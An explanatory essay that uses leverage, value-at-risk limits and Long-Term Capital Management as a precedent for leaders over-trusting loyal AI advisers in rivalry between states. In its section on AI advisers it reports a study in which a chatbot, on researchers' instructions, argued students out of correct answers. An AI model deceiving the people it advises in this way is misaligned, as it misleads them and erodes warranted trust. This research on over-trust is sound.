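# Risk models and borrowing in finance as a precedent for trusting AI in state rivalry

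## Borrowing, risk models and the question about AI

Banks and some investment funds borrow most of the money they invest, and since the 1990s many of them have used statistical models to decide how much borrowing is safe. Between 1994 and 2008, some firms that relied on these models lost far more than the models had led them to expect. Three cases come up often: the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which nearly collapsed in 1998; the limits that banks based on a measure called value-at-risk; and the Gaussian copula, a formula that banks used to price mortgage-backed securities. These cases matter outside finance because governments may come to rely on AI systems in much the same way. In both settings, the question is whether a principal (the person or institution an adviser works for) whose adviser is nearly always right takes risks that are disastrous only when the adviser is wrong.

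### What borrowing does to a loss

Suppose a bank has $100 of assets, funded by $4 from its owners and $96 of borrowing. Leverage is total assets divided by the owners' capital, so this bank's leverage is 25 to 1. If the assets lose 1% of their value, they are worth $99 and the debt is still $96. Capital falls to $3, so the owners have lost a quarter of their money. If the assets instead lose 4%, they are worth only as much as the debt, and no capital is left. The lenders bear any further loss.

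Borrowing is attractive because it magnifies gains in the same way. A 1% gain on the assets adds 25% to the owners' capital, before interest. But a loss also raises leverage, even if the bank borrows nothing more. After the 1% fall, the bank has 99 of assets on 3 of capital, or 33 to 1. To get back to 25 to 1, it would have to sell 24 of assets, nearly a quarter of what it owns, probably into a falling market.

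Real firms have worked with margins this thin. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1999), in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management*, put the average leverage at the end of 1998 at nearly 14 to 1 for the five largest US commercial banking groups and 27 to 1 for the five largest investment banks. At those ratios, a fall in asset values of about 7% wipes out the commercial banks' capital, and a fall of less than 4% wipes out the investment banks'. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crisis, found that by 2007 the ratios of the five major investment banks were, by one measure, as high as 40 to 1 (quoted in Slate's *Hock Around the Clock*), a level at which a fall of less than 3% could wipe out a firm's capital.

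But the ratio alone is a crude guide to danger. Leverage of 25 to 1 is far safer in three-month government bills than in shares, because the bills hardly ever lose the 4% that would wipe out the capital. For this reason the President's Working Group on Financial Markets gave a second definition of leverage, as economic risk relative to capital. This definition is more informative, but economic risk doesn't appear on a balance sheet and has to be estimated.

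### What a risk model takes in and puts out

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into estimates. For a trading portfolio, the main inputs are past prices and the volatility and correlation that analysts compute from them. Volatility is the typical size of a price move. Correlation is the degree to which two positions gain and lose together, on a scale from -1 (always opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together).

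Correlation does a surprising amount of the work. Suppose the bank splits its 100 of assets into 20 equal positions, each with a volatility of 1% a day. If every pair of positions has the same correlation ρ, the volatility of the whole portfolio is

1% × √(1/20 + (19/20)ρ).

The portfolio typically moves by 1.00 a day if the correlation ρ is 1, because the positions behave like a single bet, but by only 0.22 if ρ is 0, because the gains and losses mostly cancel. Managers who hold capital in fixed proportion to estimated risk could therefore hold more than four times as many assets, in the same mix and with the same capital, if they estimated ρ at 0 instead of 1. If they do, and ρ then jumps to 0.8 in a panic, the typical daily move is about four times what they planned for.

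A risk model usually produces a value-at-risk (VaR) figure, which is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability, such as 1%, over a stated period. Adrian and Shin (2014) note in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk* that banks estimate VaR from a window of past data, so the figure lags behind changes in the market.

A figure of this kind doesn't show how large the loss could be. A 1% chance of losing more than 2 tomorrow is compatible with a worst day of 2.1 or of 40. The data window may also contain no bad day. If disasters strike independently, once in ten years on average, about four in five two-year windows will contain none. Tail risk is this exposure to rare, very large losses, which ordinary data seldom show.

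Several groups act on the output of risk models. Firms use it to set limits for their traders, and senior managers use it to decide how large the firm can grow on its capital. Lenders use similar models to estimate how much a borrower might come to owe them and to decide how much collateral to demand. Regulators tie banks' capital requirements to measured risk. These decisions aren't automatic. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets said that a firm's managers must ultimately judge how much estimated risk it can safely carry on each dollar of capital. But when all these groups rely on the same few years of prices, one error can loosen several of these limits at once. The Federal Reserve asks banks to watch for a similar problem within a single firm, where many models share assumptions, data or methods.

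### Error, trust and extra risk

Accounts of models and crashes tend to merge three claims: the model was wrong about rare events, people trusted it, and their trust led them to take more risk than they otherwise would have. Only the third describes the licensing effect, which is the extra risk someone takes because a model or adviser they trust estimates that the risk is low.

The claim that reassuring risk estimates licensed more borrowing needs its own evidence. An investigator can check whether a model was wrong by comparing its forecasts with what happened, and can use memos, interviews and skipped checks to show that managers trusted it. Establishing a licensing effect requires showing that the same managers, with the same bonuses, cheap credit and competitors, would have borrowed less without the reassuring number. Perhaps they wanted to borrow anyway and would have found some other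 justification. Adrian and Shin show that large US banks tended to carry more leverage when their measured risk was low. A licensing effect would produce that pattern, but so would a good economy that lowered measured risk and made lending attractive at the same time.

The licensing effect is also reasonable in itself. A bank that learns its loans are safer than it thought should lend more, and risk models are meant to help with such decisions. The harm comes from combining a larger position with an error in the tail. Suppose two banks each have 4 of capital and use the same model, which misses the possibility of a 5% fall in the value of their assets. When the fall happens, a cautious bank with 40 of assets loses 2 and survives, while a bank with 100 of assets loses 5 and becomes insolvent. If the larger bank took on its extra 60 of assets because of the model, the model contributed to the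 failure twice, first by encouraging the growth and then by missing the fall.

Experiments with AI advisers give the best recent evidence on how far people trust a good record, but they give much weaker support for licensing, the idea that this trust leads people to take larger risks. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had 123 students discuss five reasoning questions with a chatbot and told them the right answer after each one. On the fifth question, the chatbot always argued against the student's own answer. When its position was false, it still persuaded 96% of students if it had been right on all four earlier questions, and 71% if it had been right on half of them, though these groups were small (24 and 21 students). Across all fifth questions, whether the chatbot's position was true or false, the better record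 shifted students' confidence clearly more, but the difference in how many switched sides fell just short of statistical significance. A good record therefore probably makes people more likely to accept an error. But the students staked nothing on their answers, so the experiment couldn't test whether feeling surer would lead them to bet more.

Where people did have money to allocate, trusting AI more did not clearly change how they allocated it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Participants rated the AI adviser far more trustworthy than a human one, but average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none, differences small enough to be chance. One reason may be that the human and AI advisers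 who named a sum suggested nearly the same one, so trusting the AI more gave people little reason to donate a different amount.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) is a broader study, with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, including portfolio allocation. AI advice made participants more confident that they had chosen well. It also brought the choices of people who had initially leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, even though the chatbot tended to flatter each person's initial view. Of 249 researchers surveyed for the paper, 82% had predicted that the advice would drive the two groups apart. These results count against assuming that an adviser who makes people more confident also makes them reckless.

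*The placebo effect of human augmentation* (Villa, Kosch and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a direct test, though it used a sham device rather than an adviser. The researchers fitted volunteers with an electrode cap and told them it would sharpen their minds with inaudible sounds, but it played nothing. The volunteers then turned over cards, most of which won points while a few lost many, and the number they turned measured their appetite for risk. Across the 27 people analyzed, there was no clear average difference between rounds in which they believed the device was on and rounds in which they believed it was off. But people who had expected more help from the device turned over more cards when they thought it was running. That fits a licensing effect that depends on how much someone expects from the aid. The evidence is weak, because the sample is tiny and the researchers measured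 expectations without assigning them, so optimistic people may differ in other ways.

Higher stakes might weaken all of this, since bankers and heads of government have more to lose than students do. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that access to a usually wrong AI made people more confident and less accurate when they had nothing at stake. When participants were paid for accuracy, they consulted the AI less, overrode it more often and did better. None of these studies gave people an adviser with a long, good record and let them choose how much to stake on its advice, with ruin as a rare outcome. The historical record still matters because the financial cases describe that situation.

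### When the adviser is a loyal AI

Here, an AI delegate is an AI system that faithfully advises, negotiates or acts for a leader or a state. It can make errors of judgment, but it does not scheme against its principal or secretly favor another party. Many worries about advanced AI concern systems with goals of their own. Setting those worries aside leaves the narrower problem of errors of judgment, which would remain even if engineers completely solved the problem of loyalty.

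Loyalty does not help here because the danger never came from disloyalty. A risk model has no interests and cannot betray anyone. It can only be wrong, and its users then carry the error into their own decisions. In the same way, a delegate that sincerely misjudges how a rival will respond to a threat gives its leader bad advice in good faith. Proof of loyalty could even make matters worse if it removed one of the leader's reasons to seek a second opinion. Nor can people easily tell the two kinds of failure apart. When Jones and colleagues asked students why a chatbot had been wrong every time, the students rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely. (The researchers had in fact instructed it to mislead.)

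Delegates differ from risk models in ways that could strengthen the effect. A delegate can argue for its answer rather than just give a number, and Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with a chatbot persuaded people substantially more than being given only its answer. Feedback is a bigger difference. A bank sees its profits and losses every day, but a leader may never learn whether a concession was necessary or whether a bluff would have worked. In the experiments without feedback, people accepted advice about as readily from a chatbot that was always wrong as from one that was always right. Finance also has no ready-made rules for AI that others could adopt. The Federal Reserve leaves generative and agentic AI out of its guidance on models because it considers them too new and fast-changing, and it expects each bank to work out suitable controls for itself.

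Applying the precedent to rival states would require evidence that AI delegates which do well in ordinary diplomacy still fail in rare crises, and that their assurances lead leaders to take larger risks than they otherwise would. It would also require an equivalent of leverage, such as a public commitment or a thin military reserve, that could let a small misjudgment use up a state's whole margin for error.

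## How value-at-risk limits let calm markets increase borrowing

A bank that sets its borrowing by value-at-risk can borrow more after a quiet spell in the markets, even if its willingness to take risks hasn't changed. When prices move less, the estimate of risk falls, so the same capital supports more assets. When prices start to move more again, the estimate rises and the bank has to sell assets.

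### From a daily report to a capital rule

In 1989 Dennis Weatherstone, the new chairman of J.P. Morgan, asked for a daily report that measured and explained the firm's risks. His staff developed a method that put very different positions on one scale, the amount of money the bank might lose on them. In October 1994 the bank released the method for free as RiskMetrics. MSCI's *Return to RiskMetrics* describes the release as a fifty-page technical document and free data on volatility and correlation in about twenty markets. There was little standardization at the time, and RiskMetrics became the benchmark. Firms without their own models could now estimate their risk with J.P. Morgan's method and data.

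In 1993, the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the main industrial countries, proposed a standard formula for the capital that banks must hold against trading losses. Banks asked to use their own models instead, and the Committee agreed. Under the terms in its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996), a bank using its own model had to compute VaR every day at the 99% level, for a price move equivalent to ten trading days, using at least one year of past data. Its required capital was the larger of the previous day's VaR and three times the average VaR of the past 60 business days. In the United States, a rule in the Federal Register (1996) required banks with significant trading risk to measure it with their own VaR models from January 1, 1998.

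Many banks disliked the multiplier of three, and some said their models were precise enough to do without one. The Basel Committee kept it, arguing that markets produce more extreme moves than a normal distribution allows, that volatilities and correlations can change abruptly, and that models cannot adequately capture exceptional events. It also warned that a short data window could give a very low measure of risk if it fell in an unusually long calm. But the one-year minimum it chose doesn't remove that problem, because a calm can easily last longer than a year.

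The Committee's 1995 draft would have made banks add together their VaR figures for interest rates, currencies, shares and commodities, as if all four could produce large losses at once. The Committee gave way in the final version and let banks use the correlations they had estimated between these categories, provided that supervisors found the estimates sound. This reduced the capital required of a bank with varied positions and low estimated correlations.

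The simplest VaR calculation assumes that returns follow a normal distribution with an average of about zero. Only 1% of outcomes in such a distribution fall more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average, so

99% VaR = 2.33 × volatility × position size.

For a position of 100 with a volatility of 1% a day, the one-day VaR is 2.33. Banks could multiply this by the square root of ten to get a ten-day figure of about 7.4. If VaR had been steady for 60 days, the Basel rule would require capital of three times the ten-day figure, or about 22.

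The position size is known and the 2.33 is fixed, so VaR depends on the estimate of volatility. RiskMetrics used a running average that gives recent days the most weight. Each day, the new variance (volatility squared) is 94% of the old variance plus 6% of the square of the latest return. Suppose the estimate starts at 1% and prices then move by only 0.5% a day. After 60 trading days, the estimate has fallen to 0.52%, and VaR on the position of 100 has fallen from 2.33 to 1.21. A single 5% fall in prices would then raise the estimate to 1.32% and VaR to about 3.1 on every 100 of assets.

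The formula also errs on the low side. Jorion, in *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems* (2002), tried several versions on daily data from 1980 to 2001 for US shares, US government bonds and the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. Losses should exceed a 99% VaR on 1% of days. With the normal formula and a 250-day window, they did so on 1.5% to 1.9% of days, and with RiskMetrics-style weights on 1.7% to 2.1%. Versions that allowed for more extreme moves came much closer to 1%. Banks could therefore fix much of this error, but only for losses that occur often enough to show up in the data. (Such comparisons, called backtests, have limits of their own when disasters are rare.)

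### How lower measured risk becomes more borrowing

Suppose a bank keeps its capital equal to its VaR. Let A be its assets, E its capital and v its VaR per dollar of assets. Its VaR is then v × A, and the rule requires

E = v × A, so leverage = A/E = 1/v.

A bank with 5 of capital and a v of 5% can hold 100 of assets, for leverage of 20 to 1. If a calm period brings v down to 2.5%, the same 5 of capital supports 200 of assets. The bank borrows another 100, which raises its leverage to 40 to 1. Before the calm period, a 3% fall in asset values would have cost the bank 3, or 60% of its capital. After it, the same fall costs 6, or 120% of its capital, which makes the bank insolvent.

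By its own measure, the bank has taken no extra risk. The model's estimate of the chance of losing more than the whole capital is still 1%, although the bank's assets have doubled from 100 to 200. But a 3% fall is now outside the range of losses that the capital is meant to cover, where before it was within it. The bank is about as safe as it was if such falls have truly become rarer, but if the data merely come from a lucky stretch, it has doubled its exposure to falls that are as likely as ever.

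A safety margin helps, but calm markets still increase leverage. If the bank must hold three times its VaR, its leverage is 1/(3v), which is 6.7 to 1 when v is 5% and 13.3 to 1 when v is 2.5%. A 3% fall would no longer ruin it at either level. But when calmer prices halve v, leverage still doubles, and the largest fall the bank can survive is cut in half.

The formula sets the most a bank may borrow, but the bank can borrow less. A calm market raises borrowing only if managers already wanted a larger balance sheet and the limit was holding them back, or if they come to want one because the value-at-risk figure has fallen. Both count as licensing effects, but the first requires no change in anyone's attitude to risk.

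### How the same rule forces sales

A loss forces a bank to sell assets even if its leverage target stays the same. If a bank with 100 of assets and 5 of capital loses 1, it has 99 of assets and 4 of capital, or about 25 to 1. It must then sell 19 of assets to get back to 20 to 1.

That calculation assumes measured risk stays the same, which is unlikely after a shock. If v doubles from 5% to 10%, the rule allows leverage of only 10 to 1. The bank's capital of 4 then supports only 40 of assets, so it must sell 59. It could raise new capital instead, but that is hard to do quickly, especially for a bank that has just lost money.

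The sales can cause further losses. Suppose v stays at 5%, and selling the 19 lowers the price of the bank's remaining 80 of assets by 1.25%. The bank loses another 1 and has to sell another 19. Other banks that hold the same assets also lose money, even if the original loss had nothing to do with them, and their own limits may force them to sell too. Economists call this endogenous risk, meaning risk that market participants create by their own reactions. A VaR model estimated from calm periods leaves out most of this risk, because nobody was selling under pressure then.

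The loop also operates when prices rise. If the first bank gains 1 instead of losing it, it has 6 of capital and can hold 120 of assets, so it has room to buy 19 more. Its purchases push prices up, which adds to its capital and to that of other banks with similar assets. As long as the rise is smooth, measured volatility stays low, and the limits loosen further.

### What the large US banks did

Real banks follow the formula only approximately. Adrian and Shin tested how closely, using the quarterly filings of eight large US firms from 2001 until after the 2008 crisis. Five were investment banks (Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Bear Stearns), and three were commercial banks with large trading operations (JPMorgan Chase, Citibank and Bank of America). Adrian and Shin also showed that when the total assets of US securities dealers as a whole grew or shrank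 from one quarter to the next, debt changed by almost the same amount and capital hardly changed. This supports the assumption in the examples above that a bank adjusts its size to a fixed amount of capital.

During the crisis, the firms behaved much as the rule predicts. VaR per dollar of assets rose by more than five times its normal pre-2007 variation. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2008, average leverage fell by a similarly extreme amount, while the ratio of VaR to capital barely changed. From the third quarter of 2007 to the end of 2009, leverage fell by roughly 1% for each 1% rise in VaR per dollar of assets.

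The fit is looser over the whole period. If banks kept capital equal to VaR, or to any fixed multiple of it, a 1% fall in VaR per dollar would always go with a 1% rise in leverage. In 185 quarterly observations of the five investment banks, Adrian and Shin found a rise of only 0.38% to 0.48%. At that rate, leverage rises 30% to 40% when VaR per dollar halves, rather than the 100% implied by the rule. In a 2012 version of the paper, they had claimed that the relation was statistically indistinguishable from one for one, but in the published version they found so close a match only in the crisis.

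The best evidence for the VaR rule comes from the months when banks were shrinking, but lenders and frightened managers would probably have forced them to shrink then under any rule. In the calm years before, when low VaR should have pushed borrowing up, the link between VaR and borrowing was weaker. The figures are consistent with VaR having loosened the limits on borrowing, but also with many other explanations.

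The result also depends on how one measures leverage. Adrian and Shin divide assets by book capital, the accounting value of what the owners have in the firm. If one uses the firm's stock market value instead, leverage rises in bad times, because share prices collapse while debts stay the same. Adrian and Shin use book values because they want to explain how much banks lend, which depends on total assets. That choice seems right for their question, but it means their finding that leverage rises in calm times applies only to book leverage.

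In Adrian and Shin's theory, banks keep to such a rule because their lenders impose it. A bank's owners can lose no more than the capital they put in, which tempts them to gamble with borrowed money. As a simplified example that ignores interest, suppose a bank with 100 of assets can choose between a safe investment that earns 1 and a gamble that gains 10 or loses 12 with equal probability. The gamble loses 1 on average. But if the owners have only 4 of capital, they gain 10 half the time and lose 4 half the time, an average gain of 3, and the lenders bear the rest of the loss. The owners stop preferring the gamble only when they have at least 8 of their own money at stake. Lenders who understand this will therefore refuse to let the bank's assets exceed 12.5 times its capital.

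If business conditions improve so that every outcome is better by 2, the safe investment earns 3, and the gamble gains 12 or loses 10. The owners then need only 6 of capital at stake to prefer the safe investment, so the lenders can allow leverage of almost 17 to 1. In the full model, which uses a family of distributions suited to extreme outcomes, the lenders' limit changes so that the bank's probability of default is the same in good times and bad, as it is under a VaR rule.

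The theory gives a sound reason for leverage to rise in good times, and it shifts some of the attention from bank managers to their lenders. It can't show that a faulty model allowed the borrowing, because its lenders know the true probabilities and make no mistakes. In the theory, good times are times when every outcome improves, whereas in practice measured VaR may fall just because the year was quiet. Adrian and Shin don't claim that the rule is good for the financial system, and a limit that suits each lender and borrower can still do damage when everyone adjusts together.

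### Why an accurate limit can still enlarge the worst losses

Even if the VaR figure were exactly right, an investor could stay within the limit while making the worst 1% of outcomes worse, because VaR doesn't measure how bad those outcomes are.

A contract that earns 0.5 with a probability of 99.5% and loses 50 with a probability of 0.5% has a 99% VaR of zero, because the chance of any loss is below 1%. An investor who sells ten such contracts on the same event can lose 500, but the VaR is still zero.

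An investor can end up with a position of this sort without trying to cheat. Basak and Shapiro, in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), worked out what a rational investor would do under a VaR limit. Their investor wants to make the best use of a given starting wealth but must keep the probability of ending below some floor at or under a set level, such as 1%. Protection against bad outcomes costs money, and it costs most for the worst ones, when a dollar is most valuable to everyone.

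An investor can comply with the limit most cheaply by treating three groups of outcomes differently. In good outcomes, the investor does about as well as an unrestricted investor would, with slightly less wealth because protection costs money. In moderately bad outcomes, the investor has enough protection to finish exactly at the floor. The investor leaves the worst outcomes, which have a total probability of exactly 1%, unprotected, because the limit permits losses below the floor in 1% of cases and these outcomes are the most expensive to insure.

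The limit makes large losses less frequent but more severe. In the worst cases, the investor ends up poorer than someone with no limit, because some of the wealth they would have had there went to pay for protection in the middle group. Basak and Shapiro prove that, with a standard form of risk aversion and steady market conditions, the expected size of extreme losses is at least as large under the limit as without it.

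The limit also changes how the investor responds as markets worsen. At first, the investor sells shares to protect the floor. If markets fall so far that it is unclear whether the floor can be saved, the investor buys more shares than an unrestricted investor would hold, because a recovery would bring wealth back up to the floor, and without one the extra losses fall in outcomes the limit does not cover. Once the floor is almost certainly out of reach, the investor returns to ordinary holdings.

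These results rest on strong assumptions. The investor can trade continuously at no cost, can buy protection against each possible outcome separately, and knows the true probabilities. The limit applies only once, at the end of the period. A real bank recalculates VaR daily, so a trader who is gambling on a recovery might hit the limit before the gamble pays off. Real banks also face lenders and supervisors who care about the size of a loss as well as its probability. The results show that a VaR limit can give investors a reason to accept larger worst-case losses, but they don't show how often banks respond this way. Basak and Shapiro found that a limit on expected losses, which accounts for the size of a shortfall as well as its probability, would reduce losses in the worst cases.

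Basak and Shapiro concluded that when many investors follow such limits, share prices become more volatile in falling markets and less volatile in rising ones. But in their model every restricted investor drops the limit at the same known moment, which makes prices jump. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg thought such a coordinated change unrealistic and rebuilt the model without it in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices* (2002, reprinted in a Bank for International Settlements conference volume).

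Their answer was more favorable to VaR. When half of all investors were under a limit, share prices were usually less volatile than when none were, and falls of up to 25% became less likely. Investors who protect a floor hold fewer shares in ordinary conditions, which steadies the market. But in some cases large falls became more likely. When the limit allowed a 5% chance of ending below the floor rather than 1%, falls of more than 25% were more likely than in a market without limits. A very strict floor, which allowed a loss of just 1% of starting wealth, made falls of more than 30% more likely. A strong preference for spending over saving had the same effect, since investors who spend heavily find it harder to stay above the floor.

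Both papers find that the individual investor's worst losses are larger under the limit, but they differ on how far this harms everyone else. Berkelaar and colleagues also noticed that their investors resemble people in psychological experiments, who carefully avoid small losses and then take large risks to win back what they have lost. If many traders already behave this way, a VaR limit would reinforce the habit.

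### Did VaR rules destabilize markets?

Markets fell sharply in the summer of 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt, and several commentators blamed VaR. In their account, the default raised volatility, which raised banks' VaR and pushed some banks over their limits. Those banks sold assets, their sales raised volatility again, and more banks reached their limits. The Basel rule had come into force that year, which made this account look plausible.

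Jorion argued that the Basel rule could not have done this, partly because it moved too slowly. Required capital depended on a 60-day average of VaR figures, each based on at least a year of data. For a fixed holding of US shares, the requirement rose only gradually during 1998. Even with the more responsive of the permitted methods, it did not peak until the end of November, when the crisis was over. The previous day's VaR could determine the requirement instead of the average only if VaR more than tripled overnight. With the fastest-moving weights the rule permitted, this would have taken a price move about 33 times the usual daily size.

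The rule also constrained banks little, because the commercial banks it covered already held far more capital than it required. Their sales would reinforce each other only if they held the same positions, and they didn't seem to. Jorion cites a study of six US commercial banks between January 1998 and March 2000 that found an average correlation of only 0.12 between their daily trading results. And investors had been selling into falling markets long before VaR existed, because of margin calls (lenders' demands for more collateral when a position loses value), stop-loss orders and fixed targets for leverage.

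This argument is convincing about the Basel rule in 1998, but it does not fully support Jorion's wider conclusion that there is no evidence that VaR systems destabilize markets. An average correlation over 27 months is weak evidence about the few weeks in which everyone might have been selling. Hedge funds and investment banks could use models that reacted faster than the rule allowed, and so could anyone deciding how much collateral to demand from them. Commercial banks had less freedom, because Basel required them to use the same VaR figures in their own management decisions. Jorion also wrote before the crisis of 2007 to 2009, when the leverage of large US firms moved closely with their VaR.

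More important for borrowing, Jorion's argument addresses sales in a crash but not the calm before it. A slow-moving risk measure reduces forced selling, but it also stays low for some time after conditions begin to worsen. Even a slow-moving measure will fall if the calm lasts long enough.

*Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle* (Aymanns, Caccioli and colleagues, 2015) simulates both phases together. A single bank sets its target leverage according to recent volatility, and a fund that doesn't borrow buys when prices are low and sells when they are high. With parameters set roughly to match real data, the simulation produced a slow rise in prices and borrowing followed by a crash, about every 10 to 15 years. The bank's own buying and selling was enough to generate this cycle without a large outside shock. On this view, the fall in US house prices might only have triggered a crash in 2008 that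 borrowing and risk management had already made likely. Aymanns and colleagues call this plausible but impossible to prove, which is fair for a model with one bank and one risky asset.

In the simulation, VaR-style rules performed best when the bank was small, its leverage was low and most shocks came from outside. In those conditions the bank's trades hardly affect prices, so cutting exposure when volatility rises is prudent. When the bank was large or highly leveraged, a nearly constant leverage target did better. Slower adjustment also greatly reduced the danger, which agrees with Jorion's advice that regulators should value a stable capital requirement above an exact daily forecast. But neither that advice nor the Basel rule applied directly to hedge funds, and in 1998 the most dangerous concentration of borrowing was in one of them.

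## Long-Term Capital Management: how a good record removed outside checks

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), the hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998, had one of the best reputations in finance. John Meriwether founded it after running a very profitable trading group at the investment bank Salomon Brothers, and several of his colleagues followed him. His partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 1997, and David Mullins, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. The fund began trading in February 1994. MacKenzie (2006) reports in *Arbitrage* that by August 1997 it held $126 billion of assets on $6.7 billion of capital, most of which came from banks and other financial institutions.

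### A bet that two prices would converge

Most of LTCM's trades were bets that two related prices would move closer together. A simple example is its position in Royal Dutch and Shell. Until 2005 these were two companies with separately traded shares, but they shared a single oil business and split its income 60 to 40, so their share prices should have kept a fixed ratio. In 1997 Royal Dutch was about 8% too expensive by that measure, apparently because countries taxed dividends differently. LTCM expected a change in British tax law to shrink the gap, so it bought Shell shares and sold Royal Dutch shares short, which means it borrowed and sold them, planning to buy them back later for less.

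Suppose a fund buys $100 of Shell and sells $100 of Royal Dutch short. If the oil price collapses and both shares lose half their value, the fund loses $50 on Shell and gains $50 on Royal Dutch. If Shell's price doesn't change and Royal Dutch's 8% premium disappears, the fund gains about $7. But if the premium rises to 17%, the fund loses about $8, even though nothing has changed in the oil business.

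The profit on each dollar was often much smaller than this. MacKenzie describes a trade on the swap spread, the gap between the interest rate on a government bond and the fixed rate on a swap. A swap is a contract to exchange fixed for floating interest payments. LTCM made $35 million on a position of $5 billion, or 0.7%, in eight months or less. Few investors would pay a hedge fund's fees for a 0.7% return. But LTCM had put up only $100 million to $125 million of its own capital, so its return on that capital was 28% to 35%.

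Borrowing this much seemed reasonable because the two halves of a trade canceled out most ordinary market risks. A swap-spread trade was also certain to make a profit if LTCM could hold it until the bond and the swap matured. The main danger was that the gap would widen before then and force the fund to sell at a loss. LTCM prepared for this by making investors leave their money in for at least three years and arranging long-term financing for many of its positions.

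### More leverage from less capital

After fees, the fund's investors earned 19.9% in the last eleven months of 1994, 42.8% in 1995 and 40.8% in 1996. They earned slightly less than 20% in 1997, by the end of which money invested at the start had nearly tripled.

At the end of 1997 LTCM returned about $2.7 billion to its investors, which cut its capital by 36% to $4.8 billion. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets found that the fund apparently kept its positions the same size. Its leverage on $129 billion of assets therefore rose from about 17 to 1 to about 27 to 1, or 28 to 1 by the Working Group's figure. A 3.7% fall in the value of the assets was now enough to wipe out the fund's capital, compared with 5.8% before the payout.

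The partners said that good opportunities had become scarcer, and one of them, Eric Rosenfeld, later told MacKenzie the same. Scarcity would normally be a reason to hold fewer assets. Returning capital while keeping the assets instead raises the return for everyone who stays in. If the fund earned 1% on its assets, investors would have made 17% before the payout and 27% after it. *LTCM Speaks* (Kolman, 2007) reconstructs the partners' account from people who heard their private presentations after the rescue. It reports that many investors thought the explanation was an excuse to push them out, since the partners left their own money in.

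Low measured risk may have made the payout look safe. In early 1998 the partners sized the portfolio so that its typical daily gain or loss, as estimated by their model, would be about $45 million. That is roughly $710 million a year, or 15% of the $4.8 billion in capital left after the payout. The same positions would have moved the earlier $7.5 billion by only 9.5% a year. Both percentages were below the 20% that LTCM had told investors to expect, so by this measure the fund had more capital than it needed.

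But the partners had been willing to borrow on this scale for years, with leverage ranging from 14 to 1 to 31 to 1 between mid-1994 and the end of 1997. A ratio of 27 to 1 was not unusual for a large investment bank either, though the comparison makes LTCM look safer than it was. The Working Group thought LTCM's exposure to some market risks was probably several times that of a major dealer's trading portfolio. The ratio also leaves out most of the risk in derivatives such as swaps and options. At the end of 1997 LTCM had privately negotiated derivatives on a notional $1.3 trillion, which is the sum used to calculate payments and far more than the amount at risk.

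### Why lenders asked for so little

No regulator limited a hedge fund's leverage, so the main outside check came from the banks that lent to it and traded with it. They could ask to see its positions, demand more collateral or turn it away, but they did little of this with LTCM. They accepted balance sheets and income statements that revealed almost nothing about where the fund's risks were concentrated.

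Most banks held collateral against what LTCM owed them at current prices, but they generally asked for nothing extra to cover what it might owe after a sharp price move. Suppose a contract with LTCM is worth 10 to a bank, and the bank holds 10 of collateral. If the contract's value rises to 14, LTCM must hand over another 4. If it can't, the bank loses 4, and perhaps more if the bank has to replace the contract during a market panic. The Working Group suspected that collateral had given the banks a false sense of security.

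No single bank could see the whole fund either. LTCM financed securities with about 75 firms and traded derivatives privately with about 50. It avoided using the same firm for both halves of a trade so that rivals could not copy it. A bank could watch its own dealings with LTCM every day and still not know that the fund had similar bets all over the world.

The Working Group attributed the banks' tolerance to the partners' stature, the fund's record and the chance to profit from its business. The first two are reasons to trust a fund, but the prospect of profit could have tempted even a bank that had doubts. Banks were loosening their terms to compete for hedge funds as customers, and some didn't follow their own sound lending policies when they stood to profit.

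Some evidence suggests that reputation itself mattered. Before the crisis, dealers had begun to sign agreements under which they might have to post collateral to a hedge fund as well as receive it, but typically only with the more established funds. Most of the funds that reported to the US futures regulator had leverage below 2 to 1. LTCM's leverage was more than ten times that, and its assets were nearly four times those of the next largest fund. Some of the difference in leverage must reflect strategy, because a fund that simply buys shares needs to borrow less. Even so, it's hard to believe that an unknown fund could have borrowed as much without disclosing more.

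LTCM also reassured outsiders that the fund was about as risky as an unleveraged investment in large US companies, and that its returns had almost no connection with the stock market. *Value at Risk* (Feridun, 2005) cites LTCM's claim that it should lose 20% or more in only one year in fifty. The Working Group thought that lenders might have accepted the comparison with shares, or might have had models that produced similar results. A bank with such a model could have checked LTCM's claim carefully and still missed the error. With no effective limit from outside, the partners used their own risk models to decide how much the fund could safely hold.

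### A model with safety margins

LTCM's partners assumed more risk than recent data showed. In five years of data, the correlations between the fund's positions were 0.1 or less, which made sense for bets as different as Italian bonds, US mortgages and oil shares. But the partners knew that they and other traders held many of these positions at once, which could make them move together, so they ran their analyses with correlations of around 0.3. They also assumed higher volatilities. For example, the US swap spread had typically moved by 12 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a year, and they assumed 15.

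Raising the correlation among 20 equal positions from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the portfolio's estimated volatility by about half. LTCM's model predicted that the fund's value would fluctuate by 14.5% a year, but the observed figure was only 11%. The model seemed too pessimistic year after year. The partners could reasonably infer that they were running the fund conservatively, although their evidence came only from ordinary conditions.

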